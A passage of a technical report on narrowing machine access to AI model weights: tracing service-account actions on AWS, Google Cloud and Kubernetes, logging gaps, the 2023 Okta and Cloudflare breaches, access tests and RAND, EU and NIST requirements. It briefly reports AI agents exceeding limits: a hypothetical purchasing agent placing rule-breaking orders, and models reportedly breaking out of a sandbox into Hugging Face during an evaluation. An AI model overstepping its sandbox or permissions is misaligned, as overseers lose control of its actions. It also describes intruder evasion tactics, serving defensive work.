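Every log-based method assumes that what an account did is what it should be able to do. D'Antoni and colleagues explicitly assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, reasoning that companies often run applications in a trial mode before opening them up. But the logs of an account that has been in use for two years may include requests it should not have been able to make.

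Suppose a researcher logs in to an evaluation node and uses the evaluator's role to copy a checkpoint to the scratch bucket, because it's quicker than asking for access. The tool detects that the role wrote to the bucket, so it keeps that permission in the approved policy. The next reviewer will assume that the evaluator needs it.

An intruder's actions also count as use. Someone who has stolen an account's credentials can keep a permission from being removed by using it once every 90 days. Failed attempts can matter too, because AWS's policy generation reviews refused requests along with successful ones. If an intruder on an evaluation node tried and failed to change the role's permissions, the draft policy might include the right to change them.

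On Google Cloud, a program can check which permissions it has on a resource, and Google Cloud counts every permission checked as used. An intruder looking around would probably run this check. A harmless security scanner might too, which could make an account's excess permissions look necessary for as long as the scanner keeps running.

The lab should therefore discard refused requests before deriving a policy, unless the program's owner confirms that the program needed them. It should also leave out anything that people did by hand under the account, which requires knowing who was behind each action. For the identities that can read finished weights, it's worth ignoring the old logs and instead running the exporter on a small test model, in a separate account that nobody can log in to, and taking the list of permissions from that run. Exporting a test model takes the same actions as exporting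 a real one, so the lab can then fill in the real folder and key names.

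## Tracing a shared account's actions to a person or a run

Suppose the example lab has split its old shared account into roles by stage, but researchers' scripts still run under the evaluator's role. One night CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records this entry (shortened here):

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-18T02:14:07Z",
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "userIdentity": {
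    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/evaluator/eval-node-3"
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "lab-checkpoints",
    "key": "run-042/checkpoint-360/part-001"
  }
}
```

A log entry records that a program read part of the final checkpoint at 02:14. The entry contains the role and the node, but not the person. Scripts from 40 of the lab's 60 researchers ran on that node that day, and any of the 40 could have caused the read. The scheduler's records might show that only six had a script running at 02:14, but someone whose script had already finished could have copied the credential and used it afterwards.

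### What may lie behind the entry

If someone used a stored key to the account directly, Google Cloud's log of the request includes the key's ID. Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* shows that the entry for creating the key names the employee who made it. That employee may have since shared the key with a whole team, so an investigator learns little more than whom to ask first.

More often, a person's job runs under the account, and the person's name is usually logged, but in a different entry from the read. For example, when a user starts a virtual machine with a service account attached, Google logs both names. The log entries for the machine's later reads contain only the service account's name, so the investigator has to match them to the earlier entry by machine and time.

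The person may also have had an AI agent take the action. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a hurried team runs under an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company rules. The agent has no named sponsor, and the evidence is a mix of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs. The same could easily happen with a research agent that has access to a checkpoint bucket.

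### Session names and source identity on AWS

An AWS role session can carry two labels. The first is the session name, which is the last part of the role's address in the log ("eval-node-3" in the entry above). The person or program requesting the credentials chooses this name, unless the role's trust policy requires a particular one. Each change of role brings a new session name.

AWS (2021) added the source identity so that investigators would no longer have to combine several log entries, sometimes from different accounts. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the value during the session, and it carries over when the session is used to assume another role.

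AWS doesn't check that a source identity is true. One of its sample trust policies accepts only the source identities "Saanvi" and "Diego". This works in the sample because the company's sign-in system supplies the name, but if the two typed it themselves, Saanvi could pass as Diego. For users who do type it, another sample policy accepts only the user's own sign-in name.

CloudTrail also omits the label when an AWS service acts on an employee's behalf, so a managed training job may read a checkpoint without the submitter's name in the log entry. When an outside vendor acts with delegated access, the log gives the vendor's account number instead, which identifies the company but not the person.

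### Delegation records on Google Cloud

Google Cloud adds the person's name to the log automatically. If a researcher creates a short-lived token for a service account and uses it, the log entry shows the service account and, in a separate field, the researcher. The researcher cannot edit this field. According to DZone's *Investigate Google Service Account Key Origins and Usage*, the field lists every principal in the chain, so a second impersonation adds a name instead of replacing one. However, Google sometimes redacts email addresses in its logs for privacy.

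This record exists only for impersonation, so it doesn't identify someone who logs in to a machine and uses the machine's account. Some of Google's service agents log the job's number and who created it, but others don't.

### Impersonation logs in Kubernetes

A program with permission to impersonate another user can name that user in a header when it sends Kubernetes a request, and the cluster then applies that user's rights. The sample audit entry in Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* shows both the caller and the impersonated user, so callers can't use impersonation to hide their own identity.

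It's safer if people never fill in the impersonation header themselves. Tailscale's *Configure Kubernetes RBAC for the API server proxy* describes a proxy that sets it from the user's login name. The lab's submission page could do the same, but it would then need permission to impersonate users. That permission used to cover everything the impersonated user could do, but Kubernetes 1.36 lets administrators limit it to particular actions. The old, unlimited permission still works wherever it has been granted, so the lab also has to remove the old grants.

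If a researcher creates a pod this way, the audit log records the researcher's name only on the request that creates the pod. That entry links the researcher to the pod, but the pod makes its own requests under its service account.

### Tokens that name both the person and the program

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another while acting for someone else. With impersonation, which the standard defines more narrowly than this report does, the recipient of the new token can't tell the program from the person. With delegation, the new token identifies both.

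To get a delegation token, the program sends two tokens: a subject token for the person and an actor token for itself. Suppose a researcher's coding agent submits an evaluation to the scheduler, and the scheduler then asks the lab's token broker for credentials. The main part of the scheduler's token would look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "token-broker",
  "sub": "i.moreno",
  "act": {
    "sub": "job-scheduler",
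    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent-17"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" is the program now acting, and the one nested inside it acted earlier. A longer chain would nest further.

Under the standard, recipients must base access decisions only on the main part of the token and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. The broker sees the scheduler as the current actor, so a lab that wanted to keep agents away from finished weights couldn't enforce this there. It would have to refuse to issue the token. The standard also lets the company's token server decide whether to include an actor at all. If the program sends no actor token, delegation is impossible, and the program using the resulting token looks exactly like the person.

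| Mechanism | Who sets the name | Can the user fake it? | After a second change of role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS session name | Whoever requests the credentials | Yes, unless the trust policy fixes it | A new name replaces it |
| AWS source identity | Whoever requests the credentials, or the company's sign-in system | Only if users choose the value | It stays |
| Google Cloud delegation record | Google | No | It stays, and the list grows |
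| Kubernetes impersonation header | A caller with the impersonation permission | Only with that permission, and the log also shows the caller | It covers one request |
| Token exchange with an actor | The company's token server | No | It stays if each exchange nests the earlier actors |

A thief who signs in with a stolen password will appear under the victim's name in every row.

### The entry rebuilt

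The example lab can get a more useful log entry by letting only its scheduler request the evaluator's credentials:

1. A researcher signs in and submits a job. The scheduler takes the name from the sign-in, gives the job a number and records a hash of the submitted code.
2. The scheduler requests credentials for the evaluator's role. It sets the researcher's name as the source identity, and puts the run, the job number and the start of the code's hash in the session name.
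3. AWS checks the evaluator's trust policy, which admits only the scheduler and requires a source identity:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/job-scheduler"},
  "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:SetSourceIdentity"],
  "Condition": {"Null": {"sts:SourceIdentity": "false"}}
}
```

The identity part of the log entry then looks like this:

```
"userIdentity": {
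  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/evaluator/run-042.job-88213.code-3f9c1ab27d04",
  "sessionContext": {"sourceIdentity": "i.moreno"}
}
```

A full SHA-256 hash would use all 64 characters allowed in a session name, so the full hash stays in the scheduler's records.

The scheduler's own session must not have a source identity. Nobody can change the value once it is set, so if an engineer restarts the scheduler from a session labeled with their own name, AWS will refuse everyone else's jobs. The trust policy also stops notebooks from launching a virtual machine under the evaluator's role, which the lab previously allowed. Notebooks now have to go through the scheduler, as the lab intends.

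The new entry narrows 40 suspects to one job, but it doesn't prove that I. Moreno meant to read the checkpoint. A malicious library in the script or a colleague who got into the notebook would leave the same entry. The investigator can use the code's hash to find and read exactly what ran.

### When an agent did it

If a coding agent runs under its owner's account, an investigator can't tell from the storage log which of them read a checkpoint. The lab could keep the owner's name as the source identity and put the agent's name in the session name. If the agent starts other agents under further roles, the owner's name stays on all their sessions, but each session name identifies only the agent using that session. The lab would have to reconstruct the rest of the chain from the log of role changes.

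Even with both names, the investigator doesn't know what the owner asked for. Ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but not why an agent did it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore also collects logs from its coding agent, Codex, that cover the user's prompts, approvals, tool results and the network requests that the sandbox allowed or blocked. After an alert, another AI system analyzes these logs for the security team.

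The lab could answer most questions about an unusual checkpoint read from these logs, provided the agent can't edit them. The logs also contain everything a researcher typed, so the lab should restrict who can open them.

Standards for tracing a shared account's actions are still immature. McGuinness (2026), in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, complains that companies record agents inconsistently, following their own conventions. Under the draft, every token would separately identify the registered application, the person who gave permission and the actor using the token. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identity kept coming up at an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting in San Francisco, though little of the discussion seemed new to her.

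### Reads that nobody logged

None of these labels help if the log leaves out the read, and logging of file reads is often turned off to save money. If each of the example lab's 512 training nodes reads 100 small files of training data per second, that makes about 133 billion reads over 30 days. Logging them would cost about $133,000 at the ten cents per 100,000 entries assumed earlier. Logging checkpoint reads costs much less. If the lab evaluates each of the 360 checkpoints five times, it makes 921,600 file reads. Even if the program fetches each file in 500 pieces, creating 500 log entries per read, the cost is about $460. The lab should log reads in the buckets that hold weights, including scratch buckets, and leave out the training data.

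On Google Cloud, the log of who created tokens for a service account is also off by default. Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging* says administrators can turn it on only together with the data logs for the whole IAM service. Without it, an investigator may miss a token that someone created but never used within the project. Kubernetes clusters can have a similar gap. StrongDM's *User Impersonation Mode for Kubernetes* tells customers to turn on audit logs and gives the steps for Azure's managed clusters.

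Someone who can read the weights should not be able to delete the log of that access. Within minutes, LiteLLM's attacker deleted the records of the workflows used to steal its secrets. If the example lab keeps its logs in the research account, any administrator there can delete them or temporarily switch logging off. The logs should be in write-once storage in a separate account, and an organization-wide deny policy should stop everyone outside that account from turning logging off.

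The lab can also use its training run to check that logging works. The run saves 512 files every two hours, so if two hours pass without 512 new log entries, either the run or logging has stopped.

### Okta and Cloudflare, 2023

A 2023 breach at Okta, a company that handles sign-in for other businesses, shows how a service account can mislead investigators. Okta's security chief described the breach in a public report, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). The service account could view and update customer support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the browser had saved the account's password to that profile. Okta thinks an attacker most likely got the password by compromising the profile or one of the employee's own devices.

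From September 28 to October 17, the attacker opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, which the attacker used to take over the sessions of five customers.

One of the customers, 1Password, reported suspicious activity on September 29. Okta at first suspected that 1Password had been hit by malware or phishing. Okta's investigators searched the logs for people opening files through support cases, but the attacker had gone straight to the system's Files tab, which creates a different kind of log event, so they missed the downloads for 14 days. On October 13, another customer, BeyondTrust, sent Okta a suspicious network address, which Okta used three days later to find the service account. The log was also missing the attacker's last few hours of activity, and Okta found more stolen files once it had the rest.

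A lab could make the same mistake with checkpoints. On S3, copying a file directly to another bucket appears in the log as a copy, so a search for reads alone would miss it.

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, was one of the five customers. In October, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company had contained the attack. It had replaced thousands of credentials but missed one service token and three service accounts because staff believed they were unused. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, describe how an attacker got in with these credentials in mid-November. Checking when each credential was last used would probably have corrected the mistake.

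One of those accounts had administrator rights over the company's bug tracker. The attacker used it to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep their access if Cloudflare closed the service account. On November 23 they added the service account to an administrator group, which set off an alert two minutes later. Staff shut down the service account 35 minutes after the alert and took another 48 minutes to find the fake employee account. By then the attacker had gathered 76 code repositories. Cloudflare later replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

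### Whether to ban shared accounts

A lab could avoid much of this work by banning shared accounts. Each person would use their own role, so the log would record their name. A ban is also easy to check, whereas labels are reliable only if the scheduler always fills them in correctly. An attacker who took over the example lab's scheduler could label a theft with any researcher's name.

A complete ban on shared accounts doesn't suit machine workloads very well. Giving 60 researchers their own role for each of the six stages would take 360 roles, and somebody would have to keep each one's permissions narrow. A nightly export has no person behind it, and the person who submitted a month-long run may leave the lab before it ends. Personal accounts don't guarantee a true name either, as the case of Cloudflare's fake employee shows.

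It seems better to ban only the kinds of sharing that make it impossible to trace an action to a person or a run. Nobody should know a service account's password or hold a stored key for it, and people shouldn't work by hand under a machine's role. Okta's employee could not have saved the service account's password if the account had not had one. Shared roles are tolerable for jobs if a trusted scheduler labels every session and unlabeled sessions can't use the role.

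The lab will probably have programs that don't supply labels yet, and refusing them immediately would stop their work. AWS recommends testing first and then setting a deadline. The example lab could list the unlabeled sessions logged during one full training run, fix the programs that started them, and only then add the condition to the trust policy. Any unlabeled session that nobody can explain by then needs its own investigation.

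## Judging whether machine access is narrow enough

Even if a lab splits its accounts, trims their policies and labels every session, one forgotten grant or stored key can still expose the weights. Rereading the policies may not reveal it, because a reviewer often makes the same assumptions as whoever wrote them. An assessor has to use the accounts as the machines do and record what happens. The assessor can work for the lab, as long as they didn't write the policies.

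### Attempting what each identity shouldn't do

For each identity, the assessor lists some actions that should work and some that should fail, then tries them all. Part of the list for the example lab could look like this:

| Identity | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Hand a checkpoint to the writer | Open any bucket, or get the node's credentials from the metadata endpoint |
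| Checkpoint writer | Save a new file for run-042 | Read, overwrite or delete a file, or save to run-041 |
| Evaluator | Read its assigned checkpoint | Read any other checkpoint, or save to lab-release/ |
| Notebook account | Submit a job to the scheduler | Start a pod under another service account |
| Inference server | Answer a request | Fetch the release copy, or connect to the internet |
| Build system's tester | Read source code | Get the exporter's role |

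Access tests have to run from where the program normally runs, because network rules may refuse a request from an administrator's laptop that would succeed from a training node. The tests also need to include requests that should succeed, because an expired test credential fails every attempt and would otherwise look like a perfect result. Each forbidden folder needs a small harmless file to request, since a request for a missing file fails whatever the permissions are.

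At the third of its five security levels, RAND asks for two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Reviewers test each layer alone, and a failure in either counts as a failure of the whole system. For checkpoints on S3, the layers could be the bucket policy and the key policy. The test account described earlier, which has storage rights but no key rights, checks the key policy, and an account with only key rights checks the bucket policy. Neither account should be able to read the file. If one administrator can edit both policies, the layers aren't independent, even if both tests pass.

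The lab should script these attempts and run them every night. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to have no connection to the internet still had about 300 unintended communications a year. A lab's cluster changes far more often than such a network.

### Planting a decoy checkpoint

RAND also includes honeypots, which are decoys that attract intruders and raise an alarm. Its example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. RAND says many experts think honeypots are ineffective. They may be right about a careful thief, who could compare the fake with the lab's records of real runs. But a decoy also gives the lab an easy way to test the alarm without waiting for a thief.

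The assessor could proceed like this:

1. Create a folder for a nonexistent run in the checkpoint bucket, and fill it with 350 GB of random numbers under realistic file names. Storage costs about $7 a month at the price assumed earlier. Only a few people should know about it.
2. Leave it alone for a week. Any read during that time comes from something with rights over the whole bucket, such as a backup job or a scanner, and the lab should add it to its inventory if it isn't there.
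3. Read the decoy under a test role that has access to the folder, and time how long it takes for a person to respond. Ask them who read the file.

If the person can name only the role, the lab's session labels aren't working. Response time matters too, because copying the weights takes only about six minutes. An alert that reaches someone after half an hour helps the investigation but doesn't prevent the theft.

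### Timing a copied token

In this test, the assessor copies a credential and uses it once a minute until it stops working. The credential should belong to a test role that has the evaluator's settings but can access only a harmless file, so that no real credential leaves the network.

| What the assessor does | Expected result | What a worse result means |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the copy from outside the lab's network | Refused at once | The bucket has no network condition |
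| Uses it from another node inside the network | Works for up to an hour | The role allows longer sessions than the lab thought |
| Copies the pod's identity token and exchanges it just before it expires | Access for almost two hours in total | The cluster issues long-lived identity tokens |

The assessor should repeat the test in the last row after deleting the pod, because the cloud may still accept the token. The assessor should also start a large download shortly before a credential expires and see whether the download finishes.

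Finally, the assessor asks the engineers on call to revoke a copied credential without telling them which one. If they need an hour to find and revoke it, only its one-hour lifetime limits how long an attacker could use it.

### Removing one identity

The assessor disables an identity during a small test run and sees what stops:

| What stops working | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the program that the identity belongs to | The separation works |
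| Several programs | Others share the identity |
| Nothing | The program uses another credential, still has a cached one or doesn't need the identity |

The last result is the most useful. If the lab disables the exporter's role and the export still succeeds, the exporter may be using an old stored key or the node's account instead, in which case its narrow policy has not been restricting its access.

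The identity has to stay disabled for longer than its longest credential lasts, which is up to 12 hours for the checkpoint writer and about a day for an Azure managed identity. The assessor should also restart the programs, since a serving machine with the model in memory will keep answering requests. The assessor should do this test outside the real training run, because a missed save followed by a crash there could cost the example lab about $16,000.

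### Four measures for the example lab

Tests find individual faults. To see whether access is getting narrower over time, a lab needs a few numbers that it calculates the same way each month. In this table, "before" is the example lab when all its nodes shared one account, and "after" is the lab with the changes described so far:

| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities able to read the release copy | Accounts and people with effective access, leaving out administrators | At least 61 | 5 |
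| Share of granted permissions used | Pairs of a node and a copy that it read during the run, divided by pairs that it could read | 2.3% | 57% |
| Oldest valid credential | Age of the oldest working credential that can read weights, on the run's last day | 720 hours | 1 hour |
| Share of reads traced | Checkpoint reads whose log entry leads to one person or run, divided by all checkpoint reads | 0% | 99.4% |

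The 61 identities are the shared account and the 60 researchers whose scripts could run under it. The five are the loader's role, the release tester, the scheduler, the autoscaler and the deployer. Counting only the accounts that can open weight files directly would have made the lab look worse after the changes, because four narrow accounts (the restorer, evaluator, exporter and loader) replaced the shared one. The lab also needs a separate count for each copy of the weights. The count for the final checkpoint is still over 60 unless a reviewed program sits between that checkpoint and the researchers' scripts.

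For the second measure, suppose the run restarts ten times and each of the 512 training nodes reads one checkpoint per restart. The four evaluation nodes read all 360 checkpoints, the export node reads one, and the 300 serving nodes read the release copy. Together they use 6,861 of the 294,937 pairs open at the start. After the changes, the lab grants 11,981 pairs over the month. Nearly all of the unused ones exist because the restorer can also read the second-latest checkpoint, in case the latest is damaged. The lab shouldn't aim for 100%, since that would remove access to the spare. A thief who read every checkpoint would also improve this number, so it means little without the other measures.

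The third measure assumes that the shared account had a stored key from the first day of the run. It leaves out the data keys for encrypted checkpoints, which never expire.

The fourth measure makes untraced access look less serious than it is. The example assumes the lab has labeled the evaluator's and exporter's sessions but not the restorer's. The restorer accounts for only 5,120 of 927,232 file reads, but each restart reads a complete checkpoint. A lab should investigate every untraced read, even when such reads are a tiny share of the total.

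### What RAND asks of machine access

RAND defines its five levels by the attackers that each should stop. It calls them neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but they remain the usual reference. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, built on them in July for a RAND study of how to protect research techniques. The 2024 levels bear on machine access as follows:

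| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks that affects machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, worded for "users" |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Tracking of what services, roles and processes can reach, and frequent removal of unneeded rights |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No third-party service with access to the weights, and no unneeded credentials on any device |
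| 4 | Most standard operations of leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, and automated attempts to steal the weights |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The clearest requirement is at the second level, where RAND expects the security team to know "which individuals, devices, services, roles, and processes" can reach each resource. The third level requires that "no devices hold credentials that are not required for their function". The example lab's shared account would have failed that requirement on all 817 nodes. Read strictly, the ban on third-party services would also rule out a cloud provider's service agent that can open the checkpoint bucket.

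RAND's newer control guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), is less helpful here. One of its controls for model weights is "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." Another calls for "role-based and privilege-based controls", which could cover software, but its stated purpose is also to admit only authorized personnel. Taken literally, the first control would forbid a training job from reading its own checkpoints. Nobody will apply it that way, so a lab will probably apply it to staff and not to its service accounts.

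### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. They can also show compliance by other means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The security measures are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts drafted it for the makers of the most advanced models, which they assumed would be only about 5 to 15 companies.

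Companies that sign the chapter commit to "explicitly authorising only required software and persons for access to model parameters", enforcing this with multi-factor authentication, and checking it at least every six months. They also commit to keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" and to having a security team or an automated tool review any software interface with access to the weights.

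This is a good requirement for machine access, but the six-month interval is far too long. The example lab could start and finish its 30-day run, and create and retire every identity for it, between two checks. The Code also lets each company choose which attackers it intends to stop, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), so two companies with very different protection can both comply.

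### What NIST has written

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a general catalog of security controls called SP 800-53. Its least-privilege control covers programs acting for users as well as the users themselves. The draft standard for the fifth level by Thiergart and colleagues adapts some of the catalog's other controls to AI labs, including these:

- **Software.** NIST requires "a deny-all, permit-by-exception policy" for running programs. The draft applies it to the enclaves that hold weights and bans interactive coding there.
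- **Devices.** NIST requires organizations to "uniquely identify and authenticate" the devices they choose before a connection. The draft chooses AI accelerators, which would prove their identity to each other without trusting the machines that host them.
- **Approval.** NIST requires organizations to "enforce dual authorization" for the commands they choose. The draft emphasizes operations on weights and on the keys that protect them.

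NIST's control catalog lets each organization decide which devices and commands a control covers, so a lab can follow the catalog and still leave out its checkpoint writer. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* was still urging NIST to develop voluntary security standards specifically for frontier AI developers. *Who Governs the Machine?*, published two months earlier, found no integrated framework for governing the machine identities that AI systems use.

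### Controls that only work for people

Multi-factor authentication works because someone who steals a password usually doesn't have the owner's phone or security key. A program has to keep everything it needs to authenticate on the machine where it runs, so an attacker who breaks into that machine gets both factors at once. At its second security level, RAND calls for a hardware key to be used for every sensitive interaction, or again after a short gap such as 60 seconds. This is impractical for serving nodes, because someone would have to press a button each time one of 300 nodes restarted.

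The EU Code applies multi-factor authentication to software and people in the same sentence, which leaves a lab to work out what it means for a program. These substitutes seem closest to the purpose of the original controls:

| Control for people | Substitute for software |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Proof of which machine and which code is asking, followed by a short-lived credential |
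| Background checks | Code review and a signed build record |
| Two people approve each action | Two people approve the program and its policy |
| A cap on the number of people with access | A cap on identities with effective access, including people who can run code under them |
| Closing an account when someone leaves | Deleting the identity when the run ends |

Two-person approval is the control that most obviously fails for frequent machine actions. If two people had to approve every save by the checkpoint writer, they would give 720 approvals in 30 days, many of them at night, and would soon start approving without checking. Two-person approval does work for software's rare actions, such as exporting a finished model.

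RAND's third security level allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an output-limited interface, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. These caps apply only to people, so a lab could meet all three while hundreds of nodes hold a role that can copy all the weights.

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is now mainly of historical interest, but it is unusually specific. OpenAI used Kubernetes permissions to hold research workloads to least privilege, blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations, and restricted who could create or trigger the build pipelines for its infrastructure. It managed staff access through a service it built, called AccessManager. Access to storage holding weights needed several approvers and expired unless someone renewed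 it. GPT-4 suggested narrower roles to people requesting access, and people checked the suggestions. OpenAI said that research sometimes required exceptions, with other controls to compensate.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it meets the EU Code and a California law on frontier AI. It lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging for the weights. The Code refers to "software and persons", but OpenAI limits interface access to "authorized personnel". It promises regular reviews without giving an interval, and says the granting of access "may be monitored and logged". The framework is more recent than the 2024 post and covers more risks, but it has less detail on machine access.

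Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Companies revise these documents, so anyone comparing them should check for later versions. According to the same institute's report on risk treatment, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, one of the company's own safety levels, but a safety level doesn't show how many service accounts can open the weights.

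Elsewhere, Anthropic has been more concrete about its limits on outgoing traffic, and Google about its code checks on Borg. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the draft fifth-level standard, which includes a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. The labs probably know much more about machine access than they disclose in their frameworks.

### What an outsider can't tell

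The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing RAND's second security level or getting solidly to the third, but stressed that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". Outsiders can't make a much better estimate from published documents, because these describe the kinds of control a company has but almost never how widely it applies them.

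"Authorized personnel" could mean 20 people, or those 20 plus everyone who can submit a job under an account that reads weights. The scope of a security certification can be unclear too. OpenAI's framework cites outside audits and certification to ISO 27001, a general security standard, but doesn't specify whether they cover the research clusters. In 2024 the company was still exploring which compliance standards might suit those clusters.

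Even a clear statement may not describe what happens in practice, and readers may be unable to tell from the statement alone. The May framework says that OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default". Two months later, its models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI had to rebuild much of that protection afterwards.

OpenAI withheld the details of its detection systems in 2024, which is reasonable because a thief could use those details to avoid setting off an alarm. That argument is much weaker for the four measures in this section, because a thief gains very little from knowing that five identities can read a release copy or that no credential lasts more than an hour. A lab could also publish how many of its forbidden attempts succeeded last quarter, once it had fixed the gaps that let them succeed.

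If labs won't publish these numbers, the European Commission can request them under the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The answers would depend on each lab's own inventory, so a regulator should also ask for evidence of the tests, including any attempts that should have failed but succeeded.
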